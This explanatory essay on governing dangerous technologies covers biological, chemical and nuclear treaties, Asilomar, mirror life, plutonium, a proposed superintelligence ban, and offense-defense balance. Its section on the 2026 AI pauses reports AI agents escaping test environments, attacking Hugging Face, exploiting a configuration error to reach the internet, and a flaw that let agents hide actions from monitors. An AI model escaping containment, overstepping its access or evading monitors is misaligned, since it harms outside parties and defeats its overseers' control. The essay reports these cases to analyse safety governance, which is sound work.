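### Biological and chemical weapons

In November 1969, after a review that took more than six months, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research to defence. He said the weapons' consequences were unpredictable and might include global epidemics. The decision also had a strategic reason. The United States already had nuclear weapons, and cheap germ weapons would mostly have helped countries that did not. It was therefore better off without germ weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own, and Nixon did not wait for a Soviet promise.

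The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so Soviet leaders had little reason to fear detection or punishment. Soon after signing, they set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug company but developed weapons. Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet programme.

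In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave them no right to inspect the site. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

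Inspections might not have caught the Soviet weapons programme sooner. The same equipment can grow anthrax for a weapon or make vaccines, and a country that destroys its stockpile can grow another from a small vial. The United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Still, visits to American sites might have reassured some of the Soviet officials who expected the Americans to cheat, though nobody knows how many of them would have wanted the weapons anyway.

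Chemical weapons are easier to control, because an army needs tonnes of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, created an inspectorate in The Hague called the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors verified their destruction. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles in July 2023. A member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country at short notice, though none has done so.

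The worst failures of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been failures to punish violations. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It secretly kept some, and international investigators found that its air force used sarin again in 2017. President Assad evidently thought he could survive getting caught. The United States responded to the 2017 attack with a missile strike on a Syrian airbase, and in 2021 the convention's other members suspended Syria's voting rights. But Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the Security Council, and Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in 2024.

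### Nuclear weapons: having them and using them

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and obliges them to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that they don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

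In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine countries have them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and inspectors uncovered it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. That led the International Atomic Energy Agency to adopt a stronger system in 1997 that lets inspectors look for material a government has not declared.

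The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. Many of its members never wanted a bomb, and others relied on American protection. South Korea and Taiwan both started weapons programmes and abandoned them under heavy American pressure, so their restraint depended on a dominant power that kept its own nuclear weapons.

The bargain is now under strain. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Delegates could not settle a dispute about Iran, where the United States and Israel had attacked inspected nuclear sites. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, diplomats said the Americans insisted on language faulting Iran, while Iran objected to the removal of a passage condemning the attacks. At the 2022 conference, Russia objected to references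 to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious talks about disarmament.

The treaty's members remain bound by it even without a conference document, and Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, notes that they still voice strong support for it. The greater danger is that governments will come to see forgoing nuclear weapons as unwise. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances from Russia and other states, and Russia later invaded it. Other governments can see that Iran, which has no bomb, was attacked and that North Korea, which has one, was not.

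The rule against using nuclear weapons has held better than the rule against having them. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that deterrence alone doesn't explain this. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam or the 1991 Gulf War, although neither opponent could have replied in kind. She thinks American leaders gradually came to see using nuclear weapons as morally unacceptable, partly because of public protest, and that even officials who disagreed had to take that view into account.

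Sceptics reply that prudence explains most of this restraint, since nuclear weapons would have had few good targets in Vietnam and using them would have set a dangerous precedent. The public's moral objection also appears to be weak. In a survey published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about an imaginary war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city would save 20,000 American soldiers. Nearly 60 per cent approved of the strike, even when told that it would kill 2 million civilians. If people would answer the same way in a real war, the taboo depends on a small number of leaders and officials. It does have a great advantage over the treaties, because a nuclear attack on a city cannot be kept secret.

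### When scientists hold back

Scientists sometimes agree to limit their own research before governments get involved. In 1974, soon after biologists had learned to transfer genes between organisms, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking others to postpone certain experiments. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that required stricter containment for riskier work. They also barred some experiments altogether, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

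Researchers seem to have respected the pause, which lasted less than a year. Few laboratories could do the work, and anyone who broke the pause could not have published the results without revealing the breach. Most of the scientists also shared the worry, so the situation was close to a stag hunt. From 1976 the US government made similar rules a condition of its research grants, but competition soon put them under pressure. In 1977 a team in San Francisco that was racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of DNA that the authorities had not yet approved, and later destroyed the clones. The authorities relaxed the rules over the following years as the experiments turned out to be safer than people had feared.

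In December 2024 a group of scientists called for similar restraint on mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The group warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that few predators could eat it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants. They thought creating one was at least a decade away and would take large investments.

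Some of the scientists who signed the warning had wanted to create mirror life themselves. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that they included recipients of a $3 million government grant, awarded in 2019, to design and build mirror cells. Giving up that ambition makes their warning more credible than one from people with nothing to lose, but it doesn't prove they are right about the biology. A critic quoted by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) thought their report included too little about how the immune system might respond and about the many drugs that might work against mirror bacteria.

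After a second meeting at Asilomar, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement saying that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. There was less agreement on what to forbid now. At a meeting described in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), 27 per cent of those polled wanted to prohibit research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms, 31 per cent opposed a ban and 42 per cent were unsure. Yet 80 per cent thought governments should already be considering regulation.

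Limiting work on mirror bacteria is difficult because the steps towards making one are useful in themselves. Mirror proteins last longer in the body than ordinary ones, so they might make good drugs. WHO (2026) lists mirror genomes and mirror proteomes (full sets of an organism's proteins) among the technologies that could lead to mirror life. According to BBC Science Focus, the UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to create mirror life was growing and that laboratories had already built several of the parts. A ban on the last step alone would sacrifice almost none of the benefits, but someone who ignored it might have little work left to do. Some of the people behind the 2025 statement wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of no scientist with the long-term goal of creating mirror life. They still thought self-restraint was insufficient, because a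 determined attacker will be hard to stop once the technology exists.

### Giving up a technology to avoid policing it

Restraint early on can reduce the need for policing later. Ordinary nuclear reactors produce plutonium, but it stays in the spent fuel, mixed with waste so radioactive that a thief could not safely carry it away. Reprocessing separates the plutonium so that reactors can use it as fuel. In the early 1970s the nuclear industry expected uranium to run short and planned for plants to routinely ship tonnes of separated plutonium to one another, though a few kilograms are enough for a bomb.

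The lawyer Russell Ayres warned in 1975 that a "plutonium economy" would threaten civil liberties. The government would have to investigate workers in the industry, and perhaps tap telephones and recruit informers to find people planning to steal plutonium. If somebody did steal some, the pressure to search homes without warrants would be overwhelming. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, cited Ayres's argument in his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" as an example of how a technology might make authoritarian control seem necessary, whatever its owners believed about freedom.

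In April 1977 President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States, which would have separated plutonium from spent nuclear fuel. India had tested a nuclear explosive in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes, and Carter worried that other countries would do the same. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but uranium was plentiful by then and American companies did not resume reprocessing. France, Britain and Japan did not follow Carter's example and continued to reprocess.

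France has separated plutonium for decades and is still a democracy, so Ayres and Winner were wrong if they meant that the technology makes a police state inevitable. Their weaker claim may still be right. The plutonium economy never reached the size they feared, and no free country has had to react to a large theft of plutonium. The American deferral also shows how much restraint can depend on luck. It lasted because reprocessing was unprofitable, and it might not have survived a uranium shortage.

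### The AI pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers of artificial intelligence, paused some of their work even though they are rivals and the technology is very lucrative.

In July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave this incident as one reason for slowing down. The other was preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classes as critical. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also moved resources into safety. According to Axios, the pause applied to one type of training and lasted two weeks. At the end of August, Anthropic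 announced in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" that it too had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This pause covered the training of its most capable models and lasted 11 days. Before restarting on 1 October, the company barred the models from the internet and had teams of AI agents look for ways out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI said it had made the necessary repairs and had found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

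Outsiders had to take much of this on trust. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards in use, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

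These pauses were real, but they don't show that rivals can restrain one another. A company whose agents have been breaking into other people's computers has good reason to stop and repair its defences, whatever its competitors do. It would be much harder to give up a more capable model for a year while others carried on. Anthropic once promised something close to that in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. The company said it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A company that would like everyone to slow down may make the same choice if it can't count on the others to do so.

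In a September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to the first proposal on its own. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the general aim and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. The evaluators could help each company see what the other is doing, but these commitments do not require either company to slow down.

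### A ban that has to bind everyone

If a single violator could cause a catastrophe, an agreement to renounce a technology has to cover even people who never agreed to it, and someone has to enforce it. Kurzweil made this objection to Joy's proposal of relinquishment, and it is the most serious problem for anyone who prefers restraint because they distrust central power.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe in detail what a ban on superintelligence might look like. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe. That might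 take decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

The draft treaty bans training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which is fewer than some existing models needed. Training runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which are powerful AI chips made by Nvidia, must keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years at full speed to perform 10²⁴ operations.

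Limits on chips alone would not work for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. If that continued for three years, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall below one to give the same protection, and governments would have to monitor home computers. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train. As with plutonium, the hope is that giving up one activity will limit how much everything else has to be policed.

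That policing is still considerable. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Each country would have to punish forbidden research. The draft would offer asylum to whistleblowers, and the proposal also mentions paying experts to do other work, as Western governments did for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. It estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers. Watching them would be far less intrusive than Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon. But probably millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and more of them would need watching if someone found a method that needed few chips.

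A council would run the treaty. Its two initial members, the United States and China, would each have a veto, so neither could use the council against the other. The council is therefore not a singleton, and it would not own a superintelligence, since the treaty is meant to keep anyone from having one. For other countries, the council would be much closer to a central power. They could not buy AI chips from members unless they joined, and if one tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then escalate to disrupting the work in other ways.

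The veto that protects the two great powers from the council also limits the council's power to inspect them. Under MIRI's draft, an inspection needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either could keep inspectors out of a suspicious site on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. If one country refused an inspection, the other would have to rely on its spies and satellites to find any hidden chips. The refusal would itself look suspicious, but a country that cheated might need to succeed only once.

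How well inspections would have to work depends on what the American and Chinese governments believe. If Chinese leaders thought they could control a superintelligence and use it to dominate the world, even a 90 per cent chance of detection might not deter them from cheating. If they thought a superintelligence would kill everyone, including them, they would have no reason to build one, and inspections would only need to reassure them about the Americans. Scher and colleagues are counting on leaders to conclude that it would kill everyone. They admit that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

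Parts of the plan are also becoming outdated. It lets people continue to use existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. A year later, OpenAI's agents were finding previously unknown flaws in software and escaping from research environments designed to contain them. According to the plan, a later start would probably require more invasive controls, covering how people use AI as well as how they train it.

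They accept that a government could abuse their system, but argue that the present course is more likely to end in tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This argument is strong if superintelligence is coming soon and someone could control it, but much weaker if superintelligence is a long way off, because the world would then have accepted the monitoring to prevent something that wasn't about to happen.

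It is also unclear when the monitoring would stop. The proposal is to lift the ban after researchers have a record of solving safety problems over many years and agree that their methods work, but it leaves the exact conditions open. Because the council acts only by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely.

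## Pluralism: divided power and widely shared defences

Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China could each block the council that enforces the ban. MIRI accepts this as necessary for agreement, but for pluralists it is the most attractive part of the design, because they want a world where no one is strong enough to become a protector that everyone else has to trust.

Pluralism could protect people in two ways, and either could work where the other fails. Rival powers could stop one another from doing harm, as Madison hoped the departments of the American government would. Or defence could become so cheap and common that an attack does little damage, whoever launches it.

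### Deudney's order without a ruler

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Bounding Power* (2007) that anarchy is tolerable only while people can't easily destroy one another. Two peoples on opposite sides of a mountain range can live safely without a common government until weapons can reach across the mountains. Better weapons therefore enlarge the area that needs some kind of government, and nuclear missiles have enlarged it to the whole world. But a government with power over that area could kill its own subjects, and no outsider could help them.

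Deudney's solution is an order he calls "negarchy", in which the members restrain one another so that none can attack or rule the rest. His main historical example is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The federal government had no monopoly of legitimate force, so the union was not quite a state, but its members had given up too much autonomy to be independent countries.

He thinks a world government could be even less like an ordinary state. Countries need armies and secret services largely because of other countries. A world government would have no foreign enemies, so its founders could leave out these institutions, which are the ones governments most often turn against their citizens. It would consist of arms control bodies and laws that bind the existing states to one another. The book's publisher, Princeton University Press, calls this a "mutually restraining world government"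 and adds Deudney's claim that political liberty cannot survive without new kinds of global union.

In the American example, dividing power prevented a national tyranny, but the autonomy of the southern states helped to protect slavery and so left millions of people under local tyrannies. The arrangement ended in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers.

In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Craig doubts that a negarchy could control nuclear weapons. He argues that a world government without a monopoly on these weapons could not make a nuclear-armed state obey its laws, and that sooner or later one would defy it. He also expects that the United States and its friends would run the new institutions, so Russia or China would see Deudney's order as American domination and reject it. He points out that no powerful international body for controlling nuclear arms has appeared in more than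 seventy years.

Craig prefers a world state that holds all the nuclear weapons, but his second objection applies to that too. He admits that countries will refuse to join a world state if one of them dominates it, and they would give up much more than under Deudney's plan. Both plans face the same immediate obstacle. The Carnegie Endowment observed in March 2025 that Russia, North Korea, Pakistan, Israel and several American allies felt too threatened to consider giving up nuclear protection, and that nobody could force the nuclear states to disarm.

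### Many police forces in one city

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied divided power on a much smaller scale. Many American reformers of the 1960s thought that cities had too many overlapping local agencies and wanted to merge them. Ostrom and her colleagues called these overlapping arrangements "polycentric", meaning that they had many formally independent centres of decision-making, and set out to test whether mergers would help.

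In an early study, Ostrom and her colleagues compared neighbourhoods served by the large Indianapolis police department with similar ones nearby that had small departments. Residents with small departments generally reported better service, such as faster responses. The researchers later studied 80 metropolitan areas. In her Nobel lecture, Ostrom said they had not found any case where a large centralised department did better, across several measures, than smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. Large organisations did have an advantage in some specialised work, such as running crime laboratories.

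These results suggest that a protective system need not be fully centralised. Local bodies could handle inspections and emergencies, for example, while sharing a few expensive laboratories. But the police departments were not rivals in Hobbes's sense, because they did not arm against one another and were all subject to state courts. Most of the harm from a bad department also fell on its own town, whereas a town that neglected to guard a dangerous pathogen could harm everybody.

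### Whether more nuclear states would be safer

Kenneth Waltz, an influential theorist of international relations, argued in 1981 that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons would make war less likely. Leaders often start conventional wars because they expect to win without heavy losses. Waltz thought nobody could make this mistake about a nuclear war. Even a small arsenal would deter an attack, because the attacker could never be sure of destroying every warhead, and one or two surviving warheads could destroy its cities. This would give weak countries protection they could not otherwise afford.

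Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, replied that the organisations that control nuclear weapons make mistakes no sensible leader would choose. Military officers may favour attacking a rival before it gets stronger. They may also store weapons where an enemy can easily destroy them, because moving them would be inconvenient. Organisations can also have accidents. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an airbase in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and set off the sabotage alarm. At another base, in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the alarm for pilots to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

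The conflicts between India and Pakistan since their 1998 nuclear tests provide evidence for both Waltz and Sagan. In 1999, Pakistani soldiers crossed the dividing line in Kashmir, and the fighting killed more than a thousand people. India drove them back without crossing the line, which supports Waltz's view that nuclear weapons keep wars small. But according to Waltz's theory, Pakistan should have been too cautious to start the fight, and Sagan's supporters think its generals felt free to do so because they had the bomb. In May 2025, the two countries fought again, attacking each other with missiles and drones for four days.

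Waltz's argument is about how leaders behave, and it is fairly convincing for two governments that have secure arsenals and control their own forces. Those conditions become harder to meet as more countries acquire nuclear weapons. Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, and twenty would form 190. Many of these pairs have no quarrel, but if the average risk per pair stayed the same, the total risk would be about five times as high. More nuclear states would also mean more bases where alarms might be wired wrongly.

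Mutual deterrence also depends on countries being unable to defend themselves. If one country could shoot down nearly every missile, it could attack others without fearing retaliation. This is why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. So the two forms of pluralism can conflict, at least when only one side has missile defences.

### Buterin's case for cheap defence

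Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, proposed the second mechanism in a November 2023 essay. He called it d/acc, short for decentralised, democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wanted people to develop technology quickly but concentrate on technologies that help defence more than attack and don't require a central authority. Bostrom's differential technological development also favours protective inventions, but Bostrom does not mind if a central authority controls them. Nielsen (2023) observed in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that the essay combined many ideas that people often think are in tension.

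Buterin argued that freedom depends on defence being easy. Switzerland's mountains made it hard to invade, so its cantons could govern themselves without a strong ruler to protect them. The open plains of Central Asia offered no such protection. Modern technology might protect people as mountains did. His examples include clean indoor air and quickly made vaccines against disease, hardened operating systems against hackers, and local sources of power and food for when supply chains fail. He also wanted tools against misinformation, such as Community Notes on the social network X, which shows corrections that people with different political views agree on.

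He developed the argument in *d/acc* (2025) by considering what happens if people give up one part of it. If they decentralise technology without favouring defence, a catastrophe remains possible, or somebody may offer to be the protector and stay at the top permanently. If they favour defence but slow down technology, whoever cheats will get ahead. If they favour defence but let a central authority run it, they face the problem that "the center is often itself the source of risk".

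Buterin's evidence for that last claim comes from COVID-19. Several major governments had funded research that made viruses more dangerous, and he says this may have caused the pandemic. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne. He also thinks compulsory distancing and vaccination caused a political backlash that may last for decades.

His three examples are not equally strong. The one about the virus's origin is weaker, because scientists still disagree about where it came from. The World Health Organization's (WHO) mistake is a better example, because many governments and hospitals relied on the same advice. But central institutions have done things that scattered groups would have found very hard. The WHO coordinated the eradication of smallpox, and large government contracts helped companies make COVID-19 vaccines within a year. Buterin shows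 that people should not rely on a central protector as their only source of advice or defence, but he does not show that they would be safer without one.

### A worked example with two infections

Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that might once have been five times worse than COVID-19. Most buildings already filter their air. People carry pocket devices that detect the virus, and 60 per cent of them put on a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive. The disease disappears in two months without compulsion.

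An outbreak grows when its reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, is above 1, and shrinks when it is below 1. Suppose the number is 3. If clean air cuts transmission by 40 per cent and voluntary testing halves what is left, the number falls first to 1.8 and then to 0.9. A thousand infected people would then infect 900 others, who would infect 810, and the outbreak would die out after about 10,000 cases in all.

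In this example the defences work whether the virus came from a terrorist, a laboratory or a bat, and nobody has to find who released it. They also work if many people ignore the advice, whereas Bostrom's police would have to stop nearly every attacker. But the margin is thin. Testing has to cut the remaining transmission by at least 44 per cent to bring the reproduction number below 1. If testing cut it by a third instead of a half, the number would be 1.2 and the outbreak would grow.

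The same measures would not stop an infection with a reproduction number of 12, roughly as contagious as measles. Clean air reduces the number to 7.2 and testing reduces it to 3.6, so a single case leads to about 600 new ones in the fifth round of infections. Testing would have to cut transmission by 86 per cent, not 50, to stop the growth. A vaccine that blocked 72 per cent of the remaining transmission would also be enough, but only once it had been developed and most people had taken it. An attacker will choose a pathogen like this if possible.

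### How the balance changes with scale

Whether defence can keep up depends partly on how much effort both sides make. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that in several kinds of conflict, when attackers and defenders increase their efforts together, the increase first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

In one of their models, an attacker and a defender both search a program for flaws, and the attacker can use any it finds that the defender has missed. Suppose the program has 100 flaws, and each side finds a random selection. If both find 20, the attacker can use 80 per cent of its 20, which is 16. If both find 50, it can use half of them, or 25. At 80 each, the number falls back to 16, because the defender has found most of the same flaws, and at 100 each it falls to zero.

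Similarly, a small army cannot guard a whole border, so an invader can concentrate on a weak point. In 1940 the Germans went around France's Maginot Line fortifications, which did not extend along the Belgian border. If both sides had had twice as much money, France might have closed the gap.

The pattern appears when the defender can stop an attack at any point it fully covers, and can eventually afford to cover every point. Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If the defender fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of hitting its target, then on average 10 missiles out of 100 get through, and 100 out of 1,000. More spending on both sides helps the attacker indefinitely, because interceptors would get in each other's way if the defender tried to fill the sky with them.

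Even in the software model, defence has to be nearly complete if an attacker needs only one flaw. When both sides have found 95 of the 100 flaws, the attacker can still use about five on average. The defender must find 99 to bring that average below one.

The model leaves out much that matters in practice. Programmers keep adding flaws, so defenders have to find old ones faster than new ones appear. But if both sides use similar automated tools, they tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises a more basic objection to the result, which assumes that companies will spend money on defence. If only the attackers increase their efforts, they win more often.

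Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to future research. Their conditions suggest that vaccines are an unpromising defence, since defenders have no fixed list of possible pathogens to work through. Cleaning the air is more promising because the same filter works against many different germs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that artificial intelligence may increase it.

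Shifting the balance only part of the way towards defence might not make countries safer. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They are best off when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. When attack has a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and relatively limited in their destruction. The worst case is in between, where states have to arm heavily to deter each other and any wars are large. This result fits conventional armies better than nuclear powers, between whom even a short war would be very destructive. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues more simply that, in hacking, it matters little which side has the advantage now, because the right policy in either case is to push the balance further towards defence.

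### Where pluralism breaks down

Pluralism fails most clearly when attack stays easier than defence however much people spend on protection. Bostrom's hypothetical "easy nukes" are the extreme case, since no filter or software update can protect a city from a nuclear explosion. Manipulation may be another case. An attacker trying to persuade somebody to hand over a password can measure which messages work and keep improving them. Training software to recognise every dishonest message and let the honest ones through is much harder.

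It also fails when one successful attack is enough to cause a catastrophe. Buterin is reassured by how people dealt with smog, acid rain and ozone damage, which technology caused and newer technology or better rules largely fixed. But people had years to react to those problems, and if a first mistake killed most of humanity, few people would be left to learn from it.

Rivals may also neglect safety to get ahead. A laboratory that tests its work for an extra six months bears all the disadvantages of the delay, but most of the people its caution protects live elsewhere. If its rivals are less careful, it may fall behind without making anyone safer. Buterin thinks the most likely source of an AI catastrophe is the military, and expects governments to exempt their own armed forces from any safety rules they pass. Dividing power among several armies would not solve that problem and might make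 it worse.

Defences also take time. Replacing the ventilation in most of the world's buildings could take decades. Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his first essay came from people who expect superintelligent AI within about six years, too soon for most of his defences to be ready. In response, he proposed two fallback measures. One is a way to pause most of the world's AI hardware for a year or two in an emergency. The other is to make owners of computers or laboratory equipment liable if an AI takes over their machines and uses them to cause a catastrophe. Liability would give every owner a reason to improve security without a central inspectorate, though it would be hard on a small clinic that could not afford a security expert.

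### Forcing technology to spread

Shared defences can't keep power divided if one company or government controls the most useful technology. Buterin argued in his December 2025 essay "Balance of power" that large organisations used to lose their advantages gradually, because workers moved to competitors and rivals took products apart to see how they worked. Now a company can let people all over the world use its software without letting them inspect or change it, so its knowledge spreads less. Automation also makes a very large organisation easier to manage.

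He therefore proposed that governments mandate diffusion. The European Union already does this in a small way by requiring phones to use a standard charging port. A more ambitious version would tax products according to how much of their technology the maker keeps to itself, and charge nothing to makers who share it. Governments could also let people build services that connect to a large platform without its owner's permission.

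Buterin had seen in Ethereum that power does not stay divided without effort. The people who run Ethereum's network can choose among several programs that do the same job, so a fault in one need not stop the whole network. One program, Prysm, once had a share of more than 70 per cent, which fell below 45 per cent only after people in the Ethereum community worked to reduce it.

Mandated diffusion has two drawbacks. It spreads dangerous abilities along with useful ones, so it is safe only if defences keep up. A rule suited to charging ports could be disastrous if applied to methods of making pathogens. It also needs a government strong enough to make the biggest companies share what they know, which is still a central power, though a much weaker one than Bostrom's.

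### Resilience or non-proliferation for AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar argument about artificial intelligence in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people learned to use them. They oppose keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few trusted organisations, which they call non-proliferation. They favour resilience, which means making society better at preventing, absorbing and recovering from harm.

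They think non-proliferation would be very hard to enforce, because each year more people can afford to build a model with a given level of ability. It would also create single points of failure. If millions of people depend on two or three models, one flaw can affect all those people, and whoever controls the models gains a great deal of power.

They add that a model often can't detect harmful use. A request for a persuasive email may come from a shop or a fraudster, and the text may be identical. The email filter, the browser and the bank are better places to stop the fraud because they have data on where the message came from and where the money is going. Defenders can also use AI to search their own software for flaws before they release it.

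This argument is strong for harms that are common and survivable. Banks lose money to fraud every day and get better at stopping it. The argument is weaker for rare disasters, because a society can't practise recovering from something that kills a large part of it. The slow spread of AI that Narayanan and Kapoor expect may also be bad for defence. A hospital may take years to replace its old computers, while a criminal can start using a new model on the day it appears. Some protection does reach people quickly, but it is rather centralised. A company such as Google, for example, can update a billion browsers within days.

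Supporters of non-proliferation can reply that even a temporary delay is valuable. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) considers whether the leading developers could use their better models to protect everyone from the weaker models that others will soon have, and concludes that this may not work where the technology favours attack. Even a very good model for predicting the shape of proteins might not find a cure for a poison designed by a weaker one. In that case, having many defenders is little help, and the only protection may be to keep the ability to design such poisons from spreading.

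### Who should have the best hacking models

In 2026 AI companies began to limit who could use their models' strongest hacking abilities. Under these limits, a small group of selected users gets a model's full abilities, while the public gets a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. The danger is real, since OpenAI's own agents broke out of a test that July and attacked Hugging Face.

Restriction can't last long if others catch up. Developers of open models publish the files needed to run them, so anyone with suitable computers can use the models and remove their safeguards. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. The gap varies and may be larger for hacking than for general ability, but few people expect it to last for years.

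The case for restricted release is that defenders can use those months to find and fix flaws. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, if attackers and defenders each find 50 of 100 flaws, the attackers can use 25 of them. If a head start lets the defenders find 80 before the attackers find their 50, that number falls to 10. Restricted release also takes relatively little away from the public, because people who want help with ordinary programming can still use the public version.

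But finding a flaw doesn't protect anybody until people install the fix. The attackers in this example could still use all 50 flaws against an organisation that installed none of the fixes. Releasing a fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. The selected users are likely to be large companies that already have good security. A town's water company may get no access and have no one to install the updates. And a private company decides who is worth defending, which is the kind of unaccountable central power that pluralists object to.

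Supporters of open release say that everyone should be able to examine their own systems with the best tools. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes a related argument about open-source software. The legal scholar Peter Swire thought that publishing a program's code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and publicity encourages programmers to fix them. Armies, by contrast, have little to learn from outsiders and good reason to hide their minefields. Open models also let researchers in poorer countries work without a foreign company's permission.

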